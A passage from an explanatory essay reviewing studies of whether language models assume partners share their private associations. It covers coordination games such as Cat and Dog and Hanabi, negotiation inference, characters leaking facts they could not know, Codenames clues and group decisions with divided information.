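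Hayler and colleagues studied this using Cat and Dog, a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) designed for agents that learn by trial and error.

### The game

Alice and Bob play as a team and share one score. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog at random. A wall hides it from Bob. Alice moves first and has four options:

- stop the game, which scores 1
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5
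- turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free
- leave the light off, which is also free.

Unless Alice has stopped the game, Bob then either stops it for 0.5 points or names the animal. A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can't get the animal wrong, and the team scores 5 points: 10 for the answer minus 5 for removing the wall.

The light could earn the full 10. "On means cat" works perfectly if both players use it, but so does "on means dog". Suppose Bob always names an animal, and let *p* be the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends. Signalling is then worth

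10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is more than 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. If Alice has no idea how Bob will read the light, *p* is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0, which is less than she gets by stopping. Even if 70% of possible partners shared her reading, the light would be worth only 4, so a mild tendency to read it one way isn't enough. If Bob sometimes stops when he sees only a light, she needs to be surer still. With a Bob who stops one time in five, the threshold rises to about 81%.

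Once Alice has signalled, Bob can get 0.5 by stopping, so naming an animal is better if he is more than 52.5% sure. He may therefore guess on only a slight hunch, whereas Alice acts as though she is quite confident when she signals.

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents separately, then paired the Alice from one run with the Bob from another. Each original pair had learned to signal with the light, but about half had learned one code and half the other, so the new pairs scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. The researchers' own training method makes an agent treat its partner's past moves as random, so Bob learns nothing from the light. Agents trained that way removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

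Those agents could base a convention only on what they had learned with their training partners. A language model could also base one on the words "cat", "dog", "on" and "off", and if most models linked those words in the same way, using the light could be a good choice.

### Two natural conventions

In one episode that Hayler and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that this made signalling risky. It then wrote that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. It described removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 as very safe and concluded that it could not be sure of getting the 10. It signalled anyway, on the grounds that two rational players would probably both go for the 10.

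When GPT-5.2 saw the light, it decided that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean dog, since a light is a kind of warning. It didn't consider stopping, and the team lost 10.

GPT-5.2's reasoning looks more egocentric, but its guess made sense if dog was even slightly more likely. Gemini needed to be 75% sure for its guess to make sense, and nothing it wrote supports that much confidence. It may have convinced itself that Bob would agree, which would be projection, or it may have guessed despite judging the odds to be poor.

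Gemini used the same code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself. Its code failed only with partners that read the light differently.

### A signal that carries no information

Hayler and colleagues put models in the same position 100 times, because a single episode could be a fluke. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time and usually turned on the light the rest of the time.

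A light that comes on for both animals is worse than a private convention, because nobody can learn anything from it, including another copy of the same model. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking guessed cat when the light was on and dog when it was off. With itself as Alice, it would therefore be right only when the animal was a cat, and would average 0. Ministral tended to stop when the light was off and to guess dog when it was on, which would also be right half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 over 100 games with itself, and 53% of those games ended with a score of zero or less. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50.

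A likely explanation is that Alice sees only one animal per game. A model that sees a dog can reason that a light means "look out, a dog", and a model that sees a cat can reason that "on" goes with the first animal on the list. Either reason is plausible on its own, and the model never has to consider what it would have done if it had seen the other animal.

Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice, and stopped as Bob when the light was their only clue. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has roughly a trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B.

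### New words, same game

When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. This may be because red and blue suggested no particular animal to them, so they were less sure of being understood. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall less often, and Qwen3-14B stopped the game more often when playing Alice. Translating the game into German strengthened that tendency. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending uninformative signals in every version.

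So the two small models' good play was fragile. If they had worked out that no code was safe to assume, renaming the lights should not have changed how they played.

### Playing against a copy

In one variant, each model was told that its partner was "an identical instance of yourself" playing the other role. A private convention may be enough with such a partner. If a model always links "on" with cat, its copy probably will too, and they can earn 10 instead of 5.

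GPT-5.2 apparently drew this conclusion. It removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%, and signalled in the rest. But it turned the light on for both animals. Bob can get at most 0.5 on average from such a signal, by ignoring it and stopping, so the team could average no more than

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7,

compared with at least 3.75 from removing the wall three times in four and breaking even otherwise. Qwen3-14B and OLMo also got worse. When they saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from more than 95%, and as Bob they guessed more often instead of stopping.

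Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models have no consistent idea of the natural convention but behave as though they did. The models were right to assume that a copy would share their associations, but those associations changed depending on which animal they saw. GPT-5.2 needed to check that it would send different signals for a cat and a dog before relying on a copy to read the light correctly.

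### Writing both halves of the code

The researchers also asked models to write a program that plays both Alice and Bob, which requires each model to specify what the light means for each animal. They told the models that the program would play with independently written partners, possibly from other models, and warned that incompatible conventions often cause failures. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog when a program plays with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by the other four models.

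| Model | Same program | Same model, new program | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Writing a program solved the problem of uninformative signals. Paired with itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when choosing one move at a time, but a perfect 10 when it had to write out the whole code. Writing programs did little to help different models coordinate with each other. Their programs failed in 51% of games, about as often as if Bob had tossed a coin, and averaged −0.51, whereas removing the wall would have scored 5.

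The middle column is rough because it rests on only three pairs of programs per model, but it suggests two kinds of failure. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each had a stable code that other models often didn't share, which is a private association in the full sense. Claude's programs tended to contradict one another, so the code in one program didn't reliably predict even the code in Claude's other programs.

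### Which order is the obvious one?

Most of the programs derived their code from the order of the words. Cat comes before dog, both in the alphabet and in the prompt, but the programs ordered the light's two states differently. Some put "on" first, so "on" meant cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat.

Hayler and colleagues describe the first rule as alphabetical, but "off" comes before "on" in the alphabet. "On" comes first only in the prompt, which lists turning on the light before leaving it off. A strictly alphabetical code would therefore match the 0-and-1 code but not the order of the prompt. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so a partner reading a translation might order the animals the other way round.

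A longer version of the game shows the same clash more clearly. Over ten rounds, Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the blue or the red lever is correct. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the prompt, so square meant blue, and predicted that "different LLMs likely infer the same prompt-order mapping". Gemini 3 Pro used alphabetical order, so circle meant blue, and recommended this because it doesn't depend on the order of the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the lever in the first round, after which a square meant "same as last time" and a circle meant "changed".

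Each rule is sensible, but no two are compatible. If Grok's Alice played with Gemini's Bob as described, they would lose 10 in every round. Across models, programs averaged 25 in this game, although revealing the lever every time would have earned 50.

These statements are better evidence of projection than the choices alone because they include a prediction about the partner. Grok's only evidence that other models would follow the prompt's order was that it had thought of doing so itself. Gemini's claim was more careful, since a partner may well see the options in a different order, but it still assumed that the partner would think of the alphabet. With both rules, as with "choose the only prime", the partner may think of a different rule.

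The same thing happens in a game with no words to put in order, where two players have to swap ends in a tunnel with one narrow spot. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If Claude's program heads right, both players wait. If GPT-5.2's program heads right, both try to enter the narrow spot at once, and neither can move.

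### When word order works

Models sometimes do share a convention. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each of two players holds a card numbered 1 or 2 and can't see the other's. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before choosing A, B or C too. If both choose B, they score 8 whatever their cards. To score 10, the first player has to use A and C to show which card they hold, and the second has to read the signal correctly. A misread signal scores nothing, so signalling beats the safe 8 only if the second player reads it correctly more than 80% of the time.

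This is a stricter requirement than in Cat and Dog, yet programs from different models met it easily, averaging 9.53. Nearly all of them mapped A to 1 and C to 2. Letters and numbers each have one familiar order, and everyone starts at the same end, which isn't true of "on" and "off". GPT-5.2 also wrote a cautious program that always chose B as first player but, as second player, read A as 1 and C as 2 if its partner signalled.

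Here the link between A and 1 was a genuine focal point, and a model that avoided every convention would have scored only 8. Models choosing one move at a time did worse than that. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged just under 8 even when paired with themselves, because about a fifth of their games scored zero.

In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs are slightly different, and the only way to score 10 every time is to use A for card 2 and C for card 1. The familiar code, which uses A for card 1, fails in one deal out of four and averages 7.5 even if both players understand it. Some models worked out the best code from the payoffs. Others kept the familiar one, including Claude Opus 4.5, which called its version natural. Programs from different models averaged 6.48 together, so they would have done better by always choosing B. The association that helped them in the other game hurt them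 here because only some models set it aside.

### A red arrow or a slightly better prize

Two further games set a verbal cue against the payoffs. In the Semantic Selection game, players have to choose the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, a little more than any other, while a "big red arrow" marks a different one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, and the remaining models switched between the two levers.

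The Semantic Convention game shows the effect of such a disagreement. Alice learns which of four columns is active and chooses a row from A to D. Bob then chooses a column, and they score only if it is the active one. If both use A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, they always score 1. If both use B for 1, D for 2, A for 3 and C for 4, they always score 1.01. If Alice uses the first code and Bob the second, they score nothing, whichever column is active. For example, when column 1 is active, she plays A and he reads it as column 3.

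If a share *s* of partners use the alphabetical code, using that code earns *s* on average and using the other earns 1.01(1 − *s*). The alphabetical code is better whenever *s* is above 0.502. The extra hundredth of a point hardly matters, so a player should use whichever code is more common. Claude used the alphabetical code in three of its six runs, so it would have had trouble predicting even its own choice.

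### Hints in a card game

Hayler and colleagues also tested a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards of each colour in order. This version has three colours, three ranks and a single life, and a perfect score is 9.

In one game, a yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, and a newly drawn red 1 that it could play. An earlier hint had told it that the older card was a 1. Gemini 3 Pro then gave a hint that identified both cards as 1s. Gemini meant the red one, because the earlier hint had already identified the other. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner wouldn't point to a useless card, so it thought both were safe and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored 0.

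The researchers found that mismatched assumptions of this kind caused most of the failures in this game. But GPT-5.2's part in this example is not simply projection, because human Hanabi players widely follow the rule that a hint should only point to cards worth playing. That gave GPT-5.2 a decent reason to assume the rule applied. Its habit of playing the older card first had less support. Gemini could see both cards but did not account for the fact that GPT-5.2 could not tell them apart.

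Models did better in a game where a hint can mean what it shows. One player shows a card from their own hand to point to a card in their partner's hand. When they chose one move at a time, models from different companies did about as well as people and almost always gave the hint a person would give. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 once showed a card marked 1C to point to an identical card in Grok 4.1 Fast's hand, and Grok guessed 2A. Grok had sorted both hands and noted that the hint was second in Claude's, so it chose the second card in its own. It had invented a code that would work with any hand, but only if its partner used the same code.

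### Misjudging Bob, or missing the problem?

Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that when a model signals, Cat and Dog can't show whether it misjudged Bob or failed to notice that it shares no convention with him. They also found that the models strongly tended to avoid giving up the 5 points. This suggests a third explanation, that a model could judge Bob correctly and still signal to keep the points.

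Changing the price of removing the wall would help. If it costs *c*, showing Bob the animal is worth 10 − *c*, and signalling is better when

*p* > 1 − *c*/20.

A model that switches to signalling once the price rises above 3 acts as if its chance of being understood were 85%. A model that estimates the chance at 50% should pay any price up to 9, and stop the game rather than signal at higher prices.

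A tendency to avoid losing points would also make a model switch early, so the experimenter should ask the model directly how likely Bob is to read the light correctly. A model that gives 50% and signals anyway isn't projecting. The experimenter could also describe removing the wall as scoring 5 in total, without mentioning a deduction. If signalling then became rare, the deduction would have been the main reason for it.

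Finally, Alice could choose her code before she sees the animal. If that stopped models from turning the light on for both animals, part of their error would be inventing a meaning to fit the animal they see, not only expecting Bob to share it.

### What newer models change

Most of these results come from models released in late 2025, and some of their successors play differently. Hayler and colleagues tested three newer models as Alice. With the most reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.1 Fast, which always turned on the light, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than GPT-5.2.

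Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to no longer have its predecessor's habit. As Alice, it played five games with each of four partners, including itself, and scored exactly 5 in all 20, which is the score for removing the wall every time. Grok 4.5 averaged 0 in five games with itself, but with a standard error of about 4, that average is too imprecise to tell us much.

The results for programs are probably the most out of date. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) found that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write programs that work well with unfamiliar partners in three more complex games, when the models can test and revise their code. Cat and Dog was not one of those games, so it is not known whether these models would still bet on the light.

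## Does what only the model knows distort its picture of others?

A model's view of its partner shouldn't change when nothing about the partner has changed. Researchers can test this by changing only what the model privately knows, as with the random note about a ship. Two studies from 2026 did this, one by varying the model's private stake in a negotiation and the other by varying a private fact.

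### The same negotiation with a different stake

Li and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate five issues in a job offer or a supplier contract. Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues, and the issue with the most points was its top priority. The two sides' top priorities always differed. After 160 negotiations, the researchers had a model read the fixed transcripts and infer which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators.

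The reader took no part in the deal but had a points table of its own. This table was identical to the negotiator's in the mirror version and reversed the negotiator's priorities in the inverse version. The reader identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time in the mirror version and 51.6% in the inverse version, compared with 20% for random guessing. The transcript was the same in both versions, so a reader relying on it alone would have done equally well in both.

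To see what the gap means, suppose the reader names its own top priority in a share *e* of cases. In the rest it works from the transcript and is right with probability *a*. Its own top priority is always the correct answer in the mirror version and never in the inverse one, so

mirror accuracy = *e* + (1 − *e*)*a* = 0.666

inverse accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* = 0.516.

Subtracting gives *e* = 0.15, and then *a* = 0.516/0.85 ≈ 0.61. Roughly one answer in seven came from the reader's own table. This is a simplification, because the table could also have influenced close decisions without determining them on its own.

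Some reliance on the table might be reasonable by Dawes's argument, because a reader could suppose that people with a stake in such deals tend to care about the same things. But the reader's own table is a single observation, and the reader also had a whole negotiation to draw on.

When Li and colleagues rewrote the negotiator's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone, the reader's accuracy differed by only 5.3 points. The effect of the reader's own table was about three times as large, between 13.8 and 17.5 points regardless of which model played which role in the negotiation, so the reader wasn't just easily swayed. Only one model did the reading, so we don't know how common the error is.

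### How projection can raise a score

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, usually count correct answers. In the mirror version, the model's own preferences happen to be the right answer, so it can score well by projecting them onto others, without understanding anyone.

In the baseline version, where the reader presumably had the other negotiator's table, accuracy was 53.8%. That is close to the inverse result, which makes sense because the two negotiators never shared a top priority, so projection gave a wrong answer there too. If 90% of the characters in a benchmark shared the model's top priority and the other 10% had opposite priorities, this reader would score about 65%. If the proportions were reversed, it would score 53%, though its ability would be the same. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for characters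 whose preferences match the model's and those whose preferences oppose them.

Each negotiator was also asked what its partner thought the negotiator's top priority was. Negotiators gave their true top priority 68.8% of the time, but only 51.2% of partners had identified it. Negotiators therefore overestimated how often their partners had identified their top priority by almost 18 percentage points, much as people tapping out a song overestimate how many listeners will recognise it.

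Yet 72.5% of their answers matched what the partner had said. Since only 51.2% of partners were right, at least 21% of the answers correctly predicted a mistaken belief, which pure projection can't explain. This result is less impressive because the same model answered for both sides from the same transcript, so it was partly predicting its own reading.

On one issue in each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome. An agent that assumed its partner shared its preferences would have got this right, but 76.6% of the deals missed that outcome, compared with 75.2% expected from choosing at random among the deals both sides would accept. People make the same mistake, often assuming that a negotiating partner's interests oppose theirs when they don't. The models seem to have assumed that an issue mattered as much to their partner as it did to them, but not that their partner wanted the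 same outcome, so "assumes that others are like itself" describes the error too broadly.

If a model uses itself as a guide when the evidence about someone is inconclusive, it may do so more often with a stranger in a matching game, where it has no transcript at all. But in the negotiations, the model had a payoff table that set what it was supposed to want. They therefore don't show whether something a model merely noticed, such as 1979 being prime, would affect its picture of others as strongly.

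### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

Zhang varied a fact instead of a stake. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A game character who knows no Spanish overhears them, and a companion then asks what the mechanics said. The model writing the character's reply can read the Spanish sentence, and it also has a scene description that lists the languages the character knows.

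Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that is identical except for the hidden object and place. As with the note about a ship, comparing the two versions corrects for guessing. If characters mention their own scene's fact in 75% of replies and the twin's fact in 5%, the leak rate is the difference, 70 percentage points, because they can only have guessed the twin's fact.

Across 11 open-weight models, the leak rate was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for English speech marked as inaudible. The rate was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said.

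When Zhang separately asked the models what the character could understand, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. In the scenes they got right, the leak rate was still 68.4 points. Results for inaudible speech were less clear because two models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, often misread the marking. One reply contained both the correct belief and the leak: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

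Here the model's stated belief was usually right but the model didn't act on it, whereas in the negotiation result the reader's stated belief about someone else was itself distorted. The leak was nearly as large when Zhang asked the models to write the line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. So the models may have been writing from everything they knew about the scene, without forming any view of what the character would say.

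The leak also affected predictions of what a character would do. In a second set of scenes, four of the models chose which of two places a character would search. Switching the hidden fact to favor the other place raised the rate at which the models chose that place by 49 to 63 points, even though the character had no access to the fact. Of all Zhang's results, this is the closest to a matching game, because the model picks among labelled options on behalf of someone who knows less. However, the character was not the model's partner, and the model gained nothing by predicting correctly.

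### Large differences between models and formats

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. The first two columns of figures show leak rates, in points, when the companion asked what was said. The 11 open-weight models averaged 82 and 87 on that question. The last column shows the leak rate for inaudible speech in a shorter format, followed by the rate after Zhang changed the instructions, character description, scene layout and question to match the original format.

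| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Short format, before and after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |

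When the character could understand the speech, the proprietary models passed on its content in about 99% of replies, so they weren't just being cautious. Some current models can therefore keep a character's knowledge separate from their own. Size alone doesn't explain which models can do this, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large and leaked about as much as the small models.

For some models, though, good behaviour depended on details that shouldn't matter. Gemma-4-31B never leaked inaudible speech in the short format, but its rate rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 points when only the description of the character changed. Someone who had tested either model in only one format would have been wrong about how it behaves in the other. The same may well be true of matching games, where most studies use one or two wordings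 of the task.

### A human bias that GPT-5 lacks

People show a curse of knowledge even when asked directly what another person believes. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. While she is away, her sister moves it to another container and rearranges all four. The girl still thinks the violin is in the blue container. Participants estimated how likely she was to look first in each one. Those who knew which container now held the violin rated that container 11 points more likely than those who knew only that the violin had moved. The effect was 15 points larger when the violin's new container stood where the blue one had been, which made it a more plausible place to look.

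Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated the task with language models in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (*ToM4AI 2026*). At low, medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the blue container and 0% to the true location, whether or not it was told where the violin was.

GPT-4o gave the blue container about 77% when it was told the violin's location and 43% when it wasn't, the opposite of the human bias. When it wasn't told, it tended to say where the violin might be instead of where the girl would look. GPT-4o-mini usually made this mistake in every condition. The two older models did badly, but not because of a curse of knowledge.

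GPT-5's result fits Zhang's finding that capable models can say what someone else knows or believes when asked directly. Zhang's models failed when they had to speak or choose as another person, and the displacement task never required GPT-5 to do that for the girl. GPT-5 may also have recognised the task, since stories about moved objects are a standard test in psychology.

Another test from 2025 had the opposite result. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* adapts a classic experiment in which a child discovers that a sweet box holds pencils and must say what another child would expect to find inside. In the adapted version, a model playing the interceptor guesses the secret keywords, learns the real ones, and must then say what a second interceptor would have thought they were before the reveal. On this and a second adapted experiment, the leading reasoning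 models of the time did significantly worse than older models. So GPT-5's perfect score on one familiar task is weak evidence that newer models are free of the bias in general.

The null result is also weak evidence about focal points. The girl's belief follows from the story, because she put the violin in the blue container and didn't see it move. No such fact determines which of five years a stranger will find obvious, so a model could pass every test of this kind and still predict that the stranger will choose 1979.

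In a smaller but more relevant part of the experiment, Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer. It predicted that they would give the blue container 80–85%, but they actually gave it 59–71%. GPT-5's own answer was 100%, so it may have started from that and adjusted too little, as Epley and colleagues think people do. But about half of its reasoning traces for this question mentioned research, such as studies in which 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those studies mostly used two containers, not four, so GPT-5 may have relied on the wrong evidence about people without projecting.

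### Clues that seem obvious to the person giving them

In the board game Codenames, 25 words lie on the table. The clue-giver knows which of them belong to the team and gives a one-word clue with a number, such as "Picnic, 2". The guesser sees the words but doesn't know which ones belong to the team, and tries to find two that fit the clue. If the guesser picks the one word marked as the assassin, the team loses at once. Because the clue-giver already knows the answers, a clue can seem better to them than it is.

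Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, describe a game in which GPT-4o gave the clue "Picnic" when its team still needed PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH. The guesser found PLATE, then chose JAM. A player who already has BEACH in mind can easily imagine a picnic on the beach, but a guesser has no reason to prefer BEACH to JAM. All the language models tested often gave clues that fitted one target well and the others poorly. They also overlooked dangerous links, as when Llama 3.1 gave the clue "Spark" while BOLT was the assassin.

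Pairing different players helps to show what went wrong. The researchers measured how many turns a team needed to find its words, counting a loss as 25. They tested four language models in every combination, along with simple programs that choose clues by the statistical similarity of words. I averaged their results for the four models and for the two programs that use different word statistics:

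| Team | Turns with a copy | Turns with a different partner | Losses with a copy | Losses with a different partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10.5 | 10.9 | 15% | 17% |
| Word-similarity programs | 6.0 | 12.3 | 0% | 23% |

The programs played almost perfectly with copies of themselves and badly with each other. Their clues depended on private associations, such as "Perry" for MEXICO and BERRY, which a copy shares but most people don't. The language models did about equally well with a copy and with another model, so differences in their word associations can't explain many of their failures. A copy of GPT-4o would presumably link "Picnic" to the same words as the original, but it would lack information about which ones to look for.

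This could be the curse of knowledge, but a clue-giver that never compared its clue with the other words on the table would make the same mistakes. To find out, researchers could show the model its own clue in a new conversation, without telling it which words are its team's, and have it guess. If it chose JAM there after predicting that its partner would choose BEACH, it would have overrated the link between the clue and BEACH because it knew the answer.

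In *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*, Parikh and Ghosal (2026) had three copies of GPT-4o play another word game, Connections. A setter thinks of a word and reveals its first letter. One of the two guessers then gives a clue to any word that starts with the revealed letters. If the other guesser solves it and the setter doesn't, the setter reveals another letter. The ideal clue uses something both guessers know and the setter doesn't, such as the sport one of them played at school.

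Over 19 games the agents gave 1,575 clues. The setter solved 725 of them, the other guesser got 745 wrong, and 105 earned a letter. If the setter and the other guesser each had an independent 46% chance of solving a clue, about 0.46 × 0.54 = 25% of clues would earn a letter, but only 7% did. The copies tended to solve and miss the same clues, so a guesser had almost no way to write a clue that its partner would solve but the setter would not. Clue-givers may have overrated the link in many of the 745 failed clues, but they also had good reason to make their clues difficult.

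None of these experiments paired a model's clues with a human guesser. *The Decrypto Benchmark* did include games between people and models, and found that models played worse than people overall. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compared people's and models' descriptions for ten cards from Taboo, a game where players describe a word without using certain related words. With ten guesses per card, the small model Gemma-3-4B solved 30% of cards from human descriptions, 30% from Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 25% from Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These results don't suggest that the models' associations were more private than people's, but with ten cards and a weak guesser, only a very large difference would have shown up.

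People do much better than models when a clue has to work for one listener and fail for another. In the game in *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), the clue-giver sees a list of about 12 words and is told which one is secret. An ally who knows the secret must recognise the clue among decoys, while an outsider who doesn't know it tries to guess the word. For example, "rabbit" is a good clue for "hat" because it makes sense once you think of a magician. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards clues only the ally can use, people scored 59 and the nine models scored between 10 and 35.

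This isn't good evidence of projection, however. A clue-giver who overestimates how easily an outsider will find the secret should give vaguer clues, but most of the models gave clues that were too revealing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. Its clues revealed little, but even allies who knew the secret recognised them only slightly more often than chance. It may have overestimated how obvious its links were, or they may have been too subtle for the older models that played the allies.

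The clue-giver in these games resembles a player in a matching game who notices that 1979 is prime. Both know the reason for an answer, which makes it hard to judge how many others will find it. But the clue-giver only has to lead someone to a known answer, while in a matching game no answer is right until the players agree on one.

### Failing to ask what others know

Groups of agents can also fail because nobody asks the others what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge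 is about to flood, but no agent can tell without both facts.

Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with only 30.1% after discussion for groups with the facts divided among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67%. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups got 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts.

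The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks to find the cause. Its groups normally got 23.3% right, but they got 96.7% when every agent had to state all its facts at the start, so they could combine the facts once they had them. But *PerspectiveGap* (2026) describes another benchmark, Silo-Bench, in which agents may exchange enough information and still fail to reach the right answer.

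Projection could produce this silence, since an agent that assumes the others have the same facts has no reason to mention the dam or ask about the river. In the original setup, the agents weren't told whether their information differed. Telling them that it did raised accuracy only to 36.7%, and explicitly telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. If the assumption of shared facts were the main cause, correcting it should have helped more. The weaker models also tended to agree with the first plausible suggestion, which would end a discussion early whatever they believed about each other.

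This failure can't occur in a matching game without communication, because nobody can ask anything. It matters once agents may talk before they choose. In Cat and Dog, two agents could settle what the light means with a single message, but only if one of them suspects that the other might read it differently.

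## Why would a language model treat its own association as shared?

An agent may not suspect that its partner interprets a light differently, either because it inferred the partner's interpretation from its own or because it never considered the partner. More than one of the possible explanations may be true of the same model, but they make different predictions, so experiments can test them separately.

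### Answering on the partner's behalf

The easiest way for a model to predict another player's answer is to use its own. If models do this, they should make the same guess for every partner, and they should coordinate very well with copies of themselves.

A model learns little from simulating a partner if the simulation contains only what the model already believes. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in agents that imagine the result of each possible action before choosing one. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, showing three open models the real results raised their decision accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while imagined results changed it by at most 1.2 points. Imagining did help one model, Qwen-27B, finish more tasks (90.3% instead of 81.3%), even though two-thirds of the targets it imagined weren't there. A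 note that only recalled earlier observations produced two-thirds of that gain, so most of the benefit came from reminding the model of what it knew. These agents were imagining a household rather than a partner, but a model that imagines a partner's answer may also be restating what it already believes.

The results from games only partly fit this explanation. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, the models' most common pick was 7 when they chose freely and 1 when they had to match, so they weren't just treating their own free pick as the one their partner would make. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 did worse with an identical instance, the partner for which self-simulation should work best.

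That counts against a stable simulation, but not against one in which Bob's imagined interpretation of the light depends on the animal Alice has just seen.

### Falling back on order

When no option stands out, a model may pick the first one listed or go by alphabetical order. Its choice should then change when the experimenter shuffles the list, as GPT-oss-120B's often did, and the model should rely on order less when one option clearly stands out to it.

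Order can't explain much outside lists, however. Open questions have no first option, and nearly every model asked for a car manufacturer says Toyota, which isn't early in the alphabet. Order also doesn't explain why a model would expect its partner to use the same order. The model may have considered this and decided that position was the best clue available, or it may just have needed some way to choose.

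### Choosing first and explaining later

A model may also choose an answer for an unrelated reason, such as avoiding a penalty, and then describe it as natural. Hayler and colleagues interpret Gemini 3 Pro's trace this way. They think the model adopted a code to avoid losing 5 points for removing the wall. If so, it should stop defending the code once removing the wall carries no penalty.

The trace alone can't settle the matter. Gemini argues for its code before it mentions the wall, the opposite of the order Hayler and colleagues propose, but the order in which a model writes its reasons may not match how it reached its decision.

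Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured when a language model settles on a decision. They had GPT-oss-20B move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, and interrupted its reasoning at many points to make it choose a direction. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, and in all but one the preference had settled before that statement, typically about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. Much of what a model writes may therefore defend a choice it has already made.

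But the reasoning can affect the choice. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and when the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. So a sentence such as "on should mean cat" might produce the choice in one run and merely justify it in another, and a reader couldn't tell which from the sentence alone.

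Ballestero and colleagues sorted traces by content. This doesn't solve the problem, because it shows which ideas the models wrote about but not which ones affected their answers.

### Knowing the partner's limits without using them

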